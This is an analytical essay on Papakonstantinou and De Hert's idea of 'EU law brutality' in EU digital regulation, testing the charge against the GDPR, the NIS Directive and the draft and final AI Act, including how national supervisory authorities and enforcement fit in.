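# Papakonstantinou and De Hert on "EU law brutality" in the regulation of digital technologies

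## What the authors mean by "EU law brutality"

"EU law brutality", or "regulatory brutality", is Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul De Hert's term for a way of making law about digital technology. The two, professors of law at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), claim that the European Union now regulates this field by setting complete new legal systems on top of the ones its Member States already have, with little regard for whether the new will fit the old. In *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU* (2022), they see this in the draft AI Act, the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for a regulation on artificial intelligence. The term does not refer to heavy fines or to European rules that bind companies on other continents.

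### From three blog posts to a book

The idea developed in posts on the European Law Blog, a site for academic commentary, during 2021. Papakonstantinou wrote the first post alone, in January, about the EU's new habit of giving its laws names. According to a notice from LSTS, the authors' research group at VUB, the Commission's newly released drafts of a "Digital Services Act" and a "Digital Markets Act" inspired it. On 1 April both authors published *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis* (2021), which discussed the contents of new laws. "GDPR mimesis" is their term for new EU laws that copy all three of the definitions, substantive rules and supervisory bodies of the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The draft AI Act appeared three weeks later. The third post, in July, was the first with "regulatory brutality" in its title, alongside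 the two older terms.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert expanded the posts into an article in *Technology and Regulation*, published on 21 May 2022. Routledge then published their short book with the same main title, *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU* (2024). The third of its four parts, chapters 8 to 10, is about brutality, and judging by its title, chapter 10 covers why brutality is a problem. The publisher's summary of the book follows the article's abstract almost word for word and offers no wider definition, so the 2022 wording is the one to judge them by.

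### How EU law enters a national legal system

The EU has two main instruments for legislating on technology. A regulation applies directly in every Member State, much like a national statute. A directive sets aims that each state must write into its own law, which leaves the national parliament some choice of wording, procedure and responsible authority. Until a few years ago the EU used directives for most digital matters, including data protection (1995), databases (1996) and electronic commerce (2000), but since the GDPR it has preferred regulations.

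Under the ordinary procedure, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend and adopt it. A government that finds an EU law hard to absorb has normally had a say in it, even if other governments outvoted it.

Two principles in the EU treaties also restrain the legislator. Under subsidiarity, in areas where it lacks exclusive powers, the EU may act only if Member States cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. National parliaments receive each proposal and may object on this ground. The Commission's justification for the draft AI Act is typical. It argued that no state can deal with AI alone, because AI often relies on large and varied datasets and may be part of any product that circulates in the internal market. Under proportionality, EU action must go no further than its aim requires.

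Under the principle of primacy, or supremacy, EU law prevails over conflicting national law, and national courts must set the conflicting national rule aside. The Court of Justice developed this principle in its case law, starting with *Costa v ENEL* in 1964. It is not set out in the treaties' articles.

The authors concede that brutality in their sense is "in principle impossible under EU law", and they accuse nobody of breaking the rules. The Council and the Parliament perform their roles, and the Commission observes subsidiarity and proportionality. The authors object to the content of the provisions that result, even though the procedure was properly followed.

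### The definition, and two things it leaves out

Papakonstantinou and De Hert define regulatory brutality as the EU law-maker's "almost complete disregard" of "Member States' own legal systems" when it regulates technology. In their account, the EU introduces new terms, procedures, principles and state bodies into a national legal system from the top down, with little attention to what they call backwards compatibility. In practice, they write, brutality occurs when a completely new legal system, with its own substantive law and administration, is imposed on an existing one "without much consideration for compatibility".

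They warn twice against taking the word literally. All three of their labels are naming conventions from the blog posts, kept because readers understood them quickly. They use "brutal" in a Cambridge dictionary's senses of directness, difficulty and indifference to someone's feelings, here those of the national legal systems. They say expressly that they do not call EU law brutal and do not claim that EU law-making has brutal consequences for the people it addresses.

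The definition is less exact than it looks. "Almost complete disregard" is a severe charge, while "without much consideration" is milder and much easier to prove. Papakonstantinou and De Hert also use "brutality" in two senses. In the introduction it refers to the Commission's habit of judging law by results, and in the main argument to the effect of the provisions on national law. The Commission's attitude does not settle the effect, since a careful legislator could still produce a law that fits badly in some states and a careless one might produce a good fit by luck. Most of the article's examples concern the effect, and the charge can be tested only in that sense.

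The most concrete example is Belgium. Before the GDPR, it enforced data protection through criminal sanctions and civil proceedings. Its data protection authority had no coercive powers, and the country had no experience of administrative fines in this area. The GDPR required an authority that could impose such fines, and so, in the authors' word, "brutally" forced the system to change. The article's other examples are more general. An EU law may define a term such as "data" that national law has already defined, or prescribe a way of investigating infringements that contradicts the national one. It may also demand an "independent" agency that has no obvious place in the state's administrative structure, and the agency's staff can then have trouble getting paid and insured. The resulting delays affect the people the law was meant to protect.

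This definition does not depend on how severe a law's fines are. Fines caused difficulty in the Belgian case because Belgium had never used that kind of penalty for data protection, not because of their size. A law with trivial fines could therefore be brutal in the authors' sense, while even ruinous fines would not make a law brutal if it fit national enforcement well enough.

The authors use "brutality" to describe how EU law treats the legal orders of Member States, such as Belgium or Greece, not how it treats companies outside the EU, such as those in California. They discuss the reach of EU law beyond the EU under other headings. They list the duty of non-EU companies to appoint a representative in the Union among the features that the draft AI Act took from the GDPR. They also mention the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules beyond the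 EU, as a possible justification for some brutality, because Europe may have to move fast if it wants others to adopt its model.

A more closely related debate is the old one over how much freedom EU law leaves to member states. Lawyers distinguish maximum harmonisation, which allows hardly any national variation within a field, from minimum harmonisation, which lets a state set stricter rules. Papakonstantinou and De Hert say that brutality does not depend on how much freedom a law leaves. They ask how the AI Act's provisions work alongside existing courts, agencies and procedures, rather than whether and how far a state may depart from the Act, which is a question about autonomy.

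### Act-ification: laws with official names

Papakonstantinou and De Hert use "act-ification" to describe the growing practice of giving EU laws an official short name, in brackets within the title. EU laws traditionally have numbers and very long titles. The GDPR, for example, is officially Regulation (EU) 2016/679 followed by some forty words of description. The authors count only laws whose titles include the short name. They exclude the 2016 directive on the security of network and information systems because, although it is commonly called the "NIS Directive", that name is not in its title. They withdrew two examples from their own earlier post for the same reason.

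The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 was the first of the digital Acts. Proposals for a Data Governance Act, a Digital Services Act, a Digital Markets Act, an Artificial Intelligence Act and a Data Act followed between November 2020 and February 2022. In *"Acts" and "Laws" of the European Union* (2024), Magdaléna Svobodová, a lawyer at Charles University in Prague, listed eleven Acts and three "Laws" that had been adopted or proposed.

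The EU's Joint Practical Guide for officials who draft legislation advises against giving laws short titles unless doing so "significantly aids the reader's understanding". The legal services of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission wrote the guide, and Heinemann quotes its reasoning at length in *Act* (2022). According to the guide, EU laws already have numbers to identify them, and a second label puts accuracy and coherence at risk. Adding a short title to the official title makes it even more cumbersome, and leaves open whether later laws should use the short title.

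Papakonstantinou and De Hert find this unconvincing. United States statutes have both numbers and short titles. A separate EU manual, the Interinstitutional Style Guide, already requires drafters to include less useful information in each title, such as the name of the institution that adopted the law. And the Joint Practical Guide's own example of a short title, the "Single CMO Regulation" on agricultural markets, has the name exactly where the guide advises against putting it.

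They argue that naming EU laws helps the public know about them. Under the old directives, people knew the national law that implemented a directive but seldom the directive itself. A regulation needs no such national law, so citizens have to rely on the EU text and need a name for it. By 2019, more than two thirds of Europeans had heard of the GDPR, according to a Eurobarometer survey the authors cite, but presumably few knew it as 2016/679. They add that any European can tell from the word "act" that the text is a law, without having to learn about regulations and directives.

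That last step holds in English but in few other languages. Heinemann compared the official language versions and found that the Portuguese text of all five proposals from 2020 to 2022 uses "Regulamento", the technical word that "act" was supposed to replace. German drafters began with "Rechtsakt" (legal act) and moved to "Gesetz" (statute), and Svobodová notes that by 2023 some proposals used "Verordnung" (regulation). Czech and Slovak use the neutral term "akt" and avoid "zákon", their ordinary word for a statute. Where the name catches on, the public does benefit from having a name, but hardly from the word "act". Heinemann doubts even that benefit for the Data Governance Act, whose short name is barely shorter than the phrase it abbreviates, "on European data governance".

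Act-ification is not confined to technology, although the authors thought it probably was. The Animal Health Law of 2016 had an official name three years before the Cybersecurity Act did. The name came from a compromise that the Latvian presidency of the Council proposed in April 2015, during negotiations with the Parliament. A climate law and a proposed soil law have followed. Heinemann suggests that some are called "Act" and others "Law" because different departments of the Commission drafted the digital laws and the climate law.

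The dispute over the word "law" is also constitutional. On one reading that Heinemann cites, the founders of the European Economic Community avoided the word in 1957 because it implied a state and sovereignty. The Constitutional Treaty of 2004 would have renamed regulations "European laws" and directives "European framework laws", but French and Dutch voters rejected it, and in 2007 the heads of government expressly dropped both terms. Svobodová asks whether the EU is now bringing them back without a treaty change, as a step towards a federation. She thinks federalisation is a side effect and the main aim is to set global standards, and she points to the number of named laws that bind companies outside the Union. This evidence is suggestive at best, since some named laws are purely internal. The Interoperable Europe Act, for instance, deals with data exchange between public bodies within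 the EU.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert connect act-ification to brutality. They write that "by virtue of the act-ification phenomenon" EU law applies directly and leaves the states no flexibility. Strictly, a law applies directly because it is a regulation, whatever its title. A directive can also have an act-like name, as does the Soil Monitoring Law that the Commission proposed in 2023. The NIS Directive has no such name, but they still offer it as an example of brutality. When they blame act-ification for the pressure on national law, they are best read as blaming the switch from directives to regulations.

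### A newly confident legislator

Papakonstantinou and De Hert welcome the naming of EU laws, consider the copying of the GDPR a mistake, and see brutality as a necessary evil that must have limits. They interpret all three as signs of the EU technology legislator's "new-found confidence". The EU addresses Europeans directly, instead of through their national parliaments, when it names its laws. Copying the GDPR shows its faith in a model it regards as a success, and brutality shows that it is willing to impose new rules on national systems "no matter the cost".

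They contrast this with the 1995 directive on data protection. When the EU adopted it, every Member State except Italy and Greece already had a law on the subject, and the directive largely combined those laws. There were few national laws on AI or data sharing to combine. The EU now legislates before the Member States rather than after them, and the authors expect this to become a new paradigm of European law-making.

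Papakonstantinou and De Hert describe the shift from following to leading persuasively, but their claim about the "EU legislator" needs more caution. They twice equate that legislator with the Commission, and when the article appeared, four of the laws they relied on, including the draft AI Act, were still Commission proposals that the Council and the Parliament had not finally adopted. Their evidence in 2022 therefore mostly showed how confidently the Commission drafts laws. They also admit that their choice of laws is "highly selective, if not arbitrary".

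## The legal argument and its weak points

The argument that EU law is brutal begins with the EU's powers. The EU may legislate to make its internal market work, and since almost everything digital touches that market, Papakonstantinou and De Hert treat the whole field as open to EU legislation, with state security as the notable exception. They also wonder whether the nature of the internet makes digital matters an exclusive EU competence in practice, in which case subsidiarity would no longer apply.

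Their second premise is that when the Commission turns to a new technology, Member States have either no law on it or law too recent to be integrated into the rest of their legal order. They argue that keeping up with technology is expensive and that governments expect an EU law to replace or supplement whatever they pass, so Member States tacitly leave regulation to the EU. The Commission therefore "regulates in void". With no body of national rules to reconcile, it designs a system from the top down, and national particularities get "glossed over".

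The void covers only the subject matter. Every Member State already has a civil service, courts, rules on investigations and a certification system, and the new law has to work with all of them. An agency that EU law requires may have powers and staff privileges that similar national bodies lack. If national law reserves investigative powers to particular authorities, giving those powers to the new agency can mean revising the whole system of state investigations. A new certification scheme forces changes to the existing one, and businesses may wait years before the new scheme works.

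Papakonstantinou and De Hert concede that these difficulties concern the "periphery" of the new laws, but insist that they matter once somebody has to apply the rules. This is a large concession, because delays and awkward staffing are real problems but fall far short of "almost complete disregard" of a legal system.

### Why primacy does not settle the matter

Papakonstantinou and De Hert argue that primacy, which an EU lawyer would normally expect to resolve a clash between EU and national law, needs two rules to operate. They cite the EU law scholar Bruno De Witte, who limits it to "an actual conflict between two norms" that could both apply to the same facts. They say primacy always involves some brutality when it operates, because the national rule must give way. If a state has no rule on AI or data sharing, a court has nothing to set aside, but the state must still make room for a complete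 new system, which they call "pure regulatory brutality".

Two of Papakonstantinou and De Hert's examples weaken their argument. Contradictory investigation procedures and competing definitions of "data" look like actual conflicts, and primacy applies to them.

A narrower version of the argument survives. Primacy can require a court to disregard a national rule that keeps the new agency from searching an office, but it cannot settle for the legislature which judge should authorise the search or which pay scale covers the inspectors. The state has to work these out, and "brutality" is most plausible as a name for that burden. On this version, though, it hardly matters whether the field was already regulated.

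Papakonstantinou and De Hert distinguish brutality from maximum harmonisation because of this same burden. Even a minimum-harmonisation law that requires a new agency can disturb national law it was not meant to harmonise, such as the terms on which a state employs its officials.

That distinction is sound, but Papakonstantinou and De Hert do not apply it consistently. They also call EU law brutal because directly applicable law leaves states without "the slightest space for flexibility". If flexibility makes a law less brutal, the degree of harmonisation matters after all. Their claim about flexibility is also overstated, since a regulation can leave important institutional choices to the states. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello, in *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation* (2026), describe such choices under the Digital Services Act, which governs online intermediaries. Most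 governments gave the leading role to a telecommunications regulator, while five chose a consumer or competition authority and two a specialised digital body.

### How empty was the field?

Hiltunen (2024), in *Exploring the legal making of the European digital economy*, objects to accounts that portray digital business as lawless or barely governed. Hiltunen argues that EU and national law already structures the digital economy and that companies use it to build their power. Research on the United States has traced how they do this through intellectual property, standard contracts, trade secrecy and company law, and Hiltunen wants more such work on Europe. Hiltunen also draws on the legal scholar Fleur Johns's observation that people who discover a gap in the law often call for new law. That is a reason to treat the claim that no law governs a field with some suspicion when it suits the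 legislator.

Hiltunen criticises talk of a "digital wild west", but Papakonstantinou and De Hert could reply that they mean only the absence of dedicated statutes. That reply works fairly well for the Data Governance Act, which introduced "data altruism", the voluntary sharing of data for the public good. They note that the Commission's explanatory memorandum for that law does not mention harmonising national laws as a purpose.

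The "in void" argument works badly for the Digital Services Act. In their discussion of GDPR mimesis, Papakonstantinou and De Hert say that this law has a "long regulatory history" because it builds on the e-commerce directive of 2000. The GDPR also followed two decades of national law under an earlier directive. Belgium, the paper's most concrete case, therefore had a working system that the EU changed, so the argument cannot explain what happened there.

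### Governments voted for these laws

One objection is that national ministers and an elected Parliament approve these laws. Papakonstantinou and De Hert reply that they are criticising the provisions, not the procedure. This does little to justify the word "disregard", because ministers who approve a new agency have presumably thought about where to put it. A stronger reply would be that a minister may support an AI law for its aims, while the ministries responsible for courts and civil servants discover the burden later. But then the national government shares the blame for a poor fit, and Papakonstantinou and De Hert obscure this by equating the EU legislator with the Commission.

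They also anticipate the objection that these laws are technical and work in the background, so lawyers and governments can fit them in without citizens noticing. They accept that this may be true at first, but point to data protection, where EU law began gently and became brutal later, with the GDPR.

### Directives, names and the choice of examples

Papakonstantinou and De Hert's own examples count against the idea that the move from directives to regulations produces brutality. Their first example is the NIS Directive on cybersecurity, and they add two earlier cases on a smaller scale, databases and ePrivacy, where the EU also used directives. The Database Directive of 1996 created a special right that had not existed in national laws. These cases suggest that brutality comes mainly from the novelty of the rules, especially when a state must also set up a new public body, and that choosing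 a regulation at most makes it worse.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert use "act-ification" loosely, which hides the difference between a law's title and its provisions. In their April 2021 post on the European Law Blog, they still used the term for a point about titles, which they contrasted with the content of the new laws. In their article a year later, act-ification "forces each Member State to bend" its rules of public administration, although the law's provisions are what require this.

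Papakonstantinou and De Hert's admittedly selective list of digital laws omits the 2019 regulation on how online platforms treat the businesses that sell through them. It applies directly, like the GDPR, but relies mainly on enforcement mechanisms that member states already had. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello found that some states changed little or nothing in their own law to accommodate it, whereas France and Italy worked it into several sectoral regimes. So an EU regulation on technology need not be brutal, at least not everywhere.

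### Counting the disruption

Papakonstantinou and De Hert do not provide a way to measure brutality or a threshold at which a poor fit becomes brutal. They also do not compare digital laws with other laws that require states to create authorities and procedures, such as banking or environmental laws.

Other EU lawyers seem to have borrowed from Papakonstantinou and De Hert's work more than they have argued with it, and a direct published rebuttal is hard to find. Vargas and De Gregorio, in *The Transformation of Risk Regulation*, cite the 2024 book in a footnote for the observation that risk regulation has expanded in EU digital policy. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello adopt the term "EU law brutality" and try to measure it. They count the national laws in all 27 Member States affected by the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and the 2019 platform regulation,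 with developments up to March 2026.

Every state had at least five affected laws. The Czech Republic, France and Germany stood out, and in Germany the Digital Services Act alone affected more than thirty legal instruments. They explain that the states with the most law on digital services had the most to adjust. This supports the claim that EU digital laws disturb national systems, but it undermines the claim that those laws arrive in a void, since a state with no law in the field would have little to amend.

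The totals are rough. A one-line amendment naming an authority counts as much as a rewritten procedure. For the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, the French list has seventeen entries, including the tourism code, the electoral code and a 1947 statute on newspaper distribution. Two laws appear twice. All the entries come from a single French statute on "digital space" in general. Germany has no entry under the same heading, although the German statute cited there is, by its title, an amendment to the competition act.

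A second finding against the charge is that the effect on national legal concepts was "broadly modest", because states mostly added new terms and left their old ones unchanged. The feared conflict over words such as "data" therefore seems uncommon so far. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello nevertheless conclude that the EU acted with "deliberate indifference", but counting amendments cannot support a claim about motive.

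### Brownsword's two mindsets

If the fit is often poor, whether that matters depends on what law is for. On this question, Papakonstantinou and De Hert draw on Roger Brownsword's *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), which describes two ideal types of legislator. A regulatory instrumentalist judges law by whether it achieves the chosen policy goals, while a coherentist judges it by whether its rules form a consistent and principled body of doctrine. According to Brownsword, new technologies are moving legislators from coherentism to regulatory instrumentalism, and the Commission has plainly made that move.

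Papakonstantinou and De Hert extend Brownsword's analysis of a single legal order to the relationship between two, national law and EU law. They assume that national law, being older, developed under coherentism, while the EU writes its technology law to achieve results. Brutality occurs when the EU imposes its rules regardless of the damage to the coherence of national law. For example, a state might let only prosecutors order searches because the same safeguard protects suspects throughout its law. An EU legislator who wants quick inspections of AI systems would see that safeguard as an obstacle.

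This is the most interesting step in the article, and it gives the complaint about administrative friction some depth. But Papakonstantinou and De Hert give no evidence for the assumption it rests on. National parliaments also pass many laws to achieve particular results, and if Brownsword is right about the general drift, national technology laws are moving the same way. The contrast is more convincing for old bodies of law, such as criminal procedure and administrative law, which helps their case because most of their examples come from these areas.

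Graef and van der Sloot (2024) share Papakonstantinou and De Hert's concern with coherence. The relationship between EU and national law is one of the three perspectives in their edited volume, *The Legal Consistency of Technology Regulation in Europe*, though they worry about legal fragmentation in general.

### A "necessary evil" with an unclear limit

Papakonstantinou and De Hert largely favour results over coherence. They suspect that coherentism is overrated in this field, and quote Brownsword's remark that it belongs to "relatively static and stable communities". They argue that new technologies create new problems, that other powers are competing to regulate these technologies, and that the need for speed justifies "some law-making violence". They therefore consider brutality a "necessary evil" if Europeans want to stay at the front of technology regulation, or even to export their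 model.

Whether EU law brutality is necessary depends on how well a gentler law would have worked, and the 2019 platform regulation provides a little evidence. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello report that a preliminary Commission review found lower success rates in states without a public enforcement system. This gives some support for requiring a public enforcer, but it is only a correlation, and it does not show that the enforcer had to be a new body with powers unfamiliar to national law.

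Papakonstantinou and De Hert do set a limit on brutality, which must not "break the basics" of any Member State's legal system. Otherwise, they argue, the risk of damaging the domestic legal order and alienating the people who live under it would outweigh the gains. They take this limit partly from Brownsword, who holds that regulation must preserve the essential preconditions of human social existence, or at least respect the principles a community has agreed for using technology. They also rely on Article 11(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the Commission to consult widely so that the Union's actions are "coherent and transparent".

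Neither source fully supports Papakonstantinou and De Hert's argument. A misplaced agency does not threaten human social existence, and Article 11(3) concerns the coherence of the Union's actions, not of Belgian or Greek law. The bigger gap is that they never say what the "basics" are. They call for a clear line between what a state can accommodate and what would destabilise it, but leave others to draw it. Since they place their own examples at the periphery, none of the laws they discuss clearly crosses that line, including the draft AI Act, which by their standard would be brutal but still acceptable.

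### The proposed remedies

Papakonstantinou and De Hert want a new principle of EU law that gives EU technology law precedence but requires it to respect national legal traditions. The EU could write the principle into each new law, or the Member States could amend Article 11(3) so that the Commission consults "in particular in view of Article 4 para. 2", which obliges the Union to respect national identities.

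An amendment would need ratification by every Member State and might achieve little. Article 4(2) already binds the Union and protects a state's fundamental political and constitutional structures, but certification schemes and inspectors' pay would rarely count as such structures. Adding wording to the individual laws is more realistic, particularly if it makes drafters check beforehand how each law fits national systems. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello similarly recommend that the EU consider the diversity of national systems while drafting instead of leaving it for implementation.

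Papakonstantinou and De Hert give their last remedy, "cooperative federalism", one sentence in the conclusion, where they hope that the coexistence of legal rules and spheres will reduce friction. In De Hert's later work on enforcement, the term refers to a model in which the EU harmonises the rules and sets the penalties while national authorities enforce them. The word "federalism" may mislead. Pagallo (2022), in *The Politics of Data in EU Law*, points out that EU regulations can look like federal law although the Union has only the powers its members transferred to it. For Pagallo, the success of EU digital policy depends on coordination between the EU and national levels as well as on commands from above, and accounts that focus on the commands tend to overlook this.

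However, coordination also burdens the states. The Digital Services Act, which the Commission and national authorities enforce together, led to more changes in national law than the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission enforces almost alone. The Digital Services Act's wider scope explains part of the difference, but Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello attribute part of it to shared enforcement. National authorities can enforce EU law only if the state fits them into its own administration, and the difficulties began when states had to do this. Moving enforcement to Brussels would spare the states much of this work, but they would lose control over how the law applies at home.

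## The AI Act as a test case

According to Papakonstantinou and De Hert, the draft AI Act "essentially vindicated" all three of their ideas of act-ification, GDPR mimesis and brutality. They had developed these ideas from older laws, which give some sense of how much disruption they count as brutal.

### Three older laws

The NIS Directive of 2016 created two new legal categories, "operators of essential services" and "digital service providers", and made companies in both report serious security incidents. Each Member State had to adopt a national strategy, name a competent authority and have at least one computer security incident response team. Papakonstantinou and De Hert write that most, if not all, Member States previously had only a few comparable duties in sectors such as healthcare, and so had to build "an entirely new legal edifice".

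That is roughly right about the duties but not about the institutions. Article 8 of the directive let states give the new role to an existing authority. Some states had also legislated before the directive. Germany's IT Security Act of 2015, for example, required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents.

The 1995 Data Protection Directive is the counterexample, because it drew on national laws going back to a 1970 act in the German state of Hesse. In their April 2021 post on the European Law Blog, Papakonstantinou and De Hert find only one new element in its text, a working party in which the national authorities cooperated. Yet for Italy and Greece, the two states without such a law, the directive was a complete system introduced from outside, much as the NIS Directive later was for most of the Union. Brutality therefore depends on the state as well as on the law,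 but Papakonstantinou and De Hert seldom name individual states.

They say that practically none of the GDPR's novelties, such as data portability, the right to be forgotten and the duty to report data breaches, existed in national law before it. This is a little overstated, since Germany had required companies to report certain breaches since 2009, and the authors themselves note that regulators already applied the right to be forgotten after the *Google Spain* judgment of 2014.

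Belgium remains their best case, because the GDPR changed how data protection law is enforced there. A Belgian statute of December 2017 replaced the old privacy commission with a Data Protection Authority, whose litigation chamber imposes fines that companies can appeal to the Market Court in Brussels. But the EU legislator had considered national enforcement traditions. Article 83(9) of the GDPR lets courts impose the fines in states whose legal systems do not provide for administrative ones, and a recital names Denmark and Estonia. Belgium already used administrative fines in other fields, such as competition law, so there was no legal obstacle to using them for data protection, although the task was unfamiliar. The GDPR did force a change on Belgium, but that hardly shows "almost complete disregard" for national law.

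### Three tests for copying the GDPR

GDPR mimesis matters to the charge of brutality because one of the things a new law can copy is the supervisory body, and that is where most of the trouble for national administrations starts. Papakonstantinou and De Hert set three tests:

- **Definitional:** the law has its own vocabulary for a decision-maker who acts on passive recipients, directly or through intermediaries. In the GDPR, a "controller" decides why and how to process personal data, a "processor" does so on the controller's behalf, and the "data subject" is the person the data describe.
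- **Substantive:** the law combines general principles with specific rules in the GDPR's manner.
- **Institutional:** the law sets up a dedicated system of supervision.

A law must meet all three, since plenty of unrelated EU laws have special definitions or create an authority.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert find all three in the draft AI Act. The "provider", who develops an AI system or has one developed, is the decision-maker. Importers, distributors and authorised representatives are the intermediaries, and "users" are the passive recipients. For substance, they list an exemption for private use, declarations of conformity, codes of conduct, a register of AI systems, EU representatives for foreign providers and, perhaps most importantly, a principle of accountability. The institutions are national supervisory authorities and a European AI Board.

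However, the draft fails Papakonstantinou and De Hert's own definitional test, because a "user" in the draft was a company or public body that used an AI system professionally. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that users in the public sector are "the authorities, rather than the citizens". A hospital with a diagnostic system would have been a user, with a duty to monitor the system and report new risks, but its patients would have had no defined role. The user therefore resembles the GDPR's controller more than its data subject.

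The definitional test is also loose. In 2021 Papakonstantinou and De Hert matched the "data holders" of the draft Data Governance Act with the GDPR's data subjects, and its "data users" with controllers. A year later they reversed the matches. If both versions seem plausible, the test cannot exclude much.

Their view of the Digital Services Act changed too. In the European Law Blog post they found "not a trace" of the data protection scheme in the proposal for that act or in the Digital Markets Act. In 2022 they found partial mimesis in the Digital Services Act, because its national coordinators, European board and arrangements for cross-border cases resembled the GDPR's. Both judgments concern the Commission's proposal of December 2020. The second describes the proposal better, but partial mimesis is hard to reconcile with a test that requires all three elements.

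### The product safety reading

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius show that much of the draft AI Act's wording comes from a different source, a 2008 EU decision on the marketing of products. The rules for high-risk AI follow the New Legislative Framework, an approach dating back to 1985 that the EU applies to goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under this approach, the manufacturer checks a product against essential requirements set by law, documents the result, attaches the CE mark and may then sell the product throughout the Union. Public authorities mostly check the product after it goes on sale. The draft applied the same sequence to AI systems, and its public register appears to follow the one for medical devices.

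Papakonstantinou and De Hert anticipate this objection and answer it in footnote 81. They accept the Act's "external similarities" with product law, which the Commission itself acknowledged, but consider the GDPR's rights-based approach "unmissable". They argue that product law has no principle of accountability, no requirement that its authorities be "impartial and objective", and no body like the AI Board.

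Their first two points are weak. The articles they cite for accountability require providers and importers to give the authorities documents demonstrating conformity, but the 2008 decision had already put nearly the same duty on manufacturers and importers. On impartiality, Article 11 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation already required product authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". Data protection authorities must also be independent of the government, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no such guarantee for the authorities in the draft AI Act.

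The point about the AI Board is fairer, since product law's network of authorities is less prominent. But the Board's guidance was only advisory, whereas the GDPR's board can take binding decisions. In 2021 Papakonstantinou and De Hert themselves saw "little relationship" between the GDPR's board and the one in the draft Data Governance Act, because the latter was just an expert body.

Product safety does not explain everything in the Act either. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) call the Act a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. Kaminski (2026) places product safety at the core of the final Act but notes that the later provisions on general-purpose AI depart from it. The final Act also requires some deployers, called "users" in the draft, to assess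 how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. Since 2026 they may reuse parts of the impact assessment they made under the GDPR. On this point the final text is closer to the GDPR than the draft was.

Reading the AI Act as product safety law both weakens and supports the charge of brutality. Member States have inspected products for decades, so the Act's main enforcement system was familiar to them. But the draft gave product inspectors unfamiliar tasks. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that inspectors would have to look for undisclosed deepfakes on social networks, judge manipulative digital practices and scrutinise automated welfare systems. The Commission expected this to require between one and 25 extra full-time staff per state, an estimate Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered "dangerously optimistic". An existing authority with unfamiliar tasks can fit a legal system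 as badly as a new authority does, and Papakonstantinou and De Hert could have made more of this.

### From the draft to the amended Act

Papakonstantinou and De Hert say the draft AI Act would impose new definitions, procedures and principles on the Member States, as well as "a completely new state mechanism".

The draft had 44 definitions, the Act of 2024 has 68, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more, for small and medium-sized enterprises and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps". The definition of AI itself changed from software built with listed techniques to a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. These terms apply for the purposes of the Act, however, and a state can usually keep its own vocabulary.

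Papakonstantinou and De Hert cite the classification of systems as high-risk and the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as examples of new procedures and principles. Both are new, but they mainly burden companies. The final text gives states more to do. Regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing AI before it goes on sale, were optional in the draft, but the final text requires each state to have at least one by 2 August 2027, although it may share one with other states. The Council and the Parliament also added the chapter on general-purpose models, as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows, but the Commission enforces it.

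The claim about a new state mechanism matters most, but it misdescribes what the law requires. Papakonstantinou and De Hert base it on Article 59 of the draft, which let states either establish new authorities or designate existing ones. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the Commission did not foresee the automatic creation of any new national body. Article 70 of the final Act keeps the choice. Each state needs at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the private bodies that certify AI systems. Existing agencies can fill both roles.

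For several kinds of high-risk AI, the final Act even builds on the existing division of work between authorities. The authority that already inspects medical devices normally supervises the AI in them, and financial supervisors normally supervise the AI that banks use. For policing, migration and the courts, a state must choose its data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. This last rule restricts the state most, but every Member State already has a data protection authority.

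### Example: supervising a recruitment tool

The AI Act classifies software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, and the main rules for such software will apply from 2 December 2027. No product inspectorate obviously covers this field, so each member state must pick an authority, such as the labour inspectorate, the data protection authority or the telecommunications regulator. The national parliament will probably need to pass a statute to extend that authority's remit, and the authority will need staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights. The state must also designate one market surveillance authority as the single point of contact for the Act.

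The authority then needs investigative powers, including access to training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. Papakonstantinou and De Hert fear that such requirements force a state to revise its whole system of investigations. But most of these powers come from Article 14 of the 2019 market surveillance regulation, which lets the authority use them directly, act through other public bodies or apply to a court. A state can therefore keep a rule that only judges may authorise searches.

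The Act is similarly flexible on penalties. Each member state must write its own rules on them, within the Act's ceilings, and decide how far they apply to public bodies. Article 99(9) allows courts or other bodies to impose the fines if the national legal system requires it. A state that has always left punishment to its courts therefore need not face the difficulty Belgium once had.

Under the 2026 amendments, if the same company provides the software and the general-purpose model it runs on, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has exclusive power to supervise the provider. The employer that uses the software remains under the national authority unless it belongs to the same group as the provider. When supervision is split this way, the state has less technical work, but its authority must coordinate with the AI Office.

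The amendments also contain the clearest intrusion into a national procedure. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must ask for it. The judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not demand the AI Office's file or review whether the inspection is necessary, even if national judges normally do so. "Brutal" describes this rule better than it describes most of Papakonstantinou and De Hert's own examples. Still, EU competition law has limited national judges in the same way since Regulation 1/2003, so the rule is neither new nor specific to technology.

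### Scope, reach and fines

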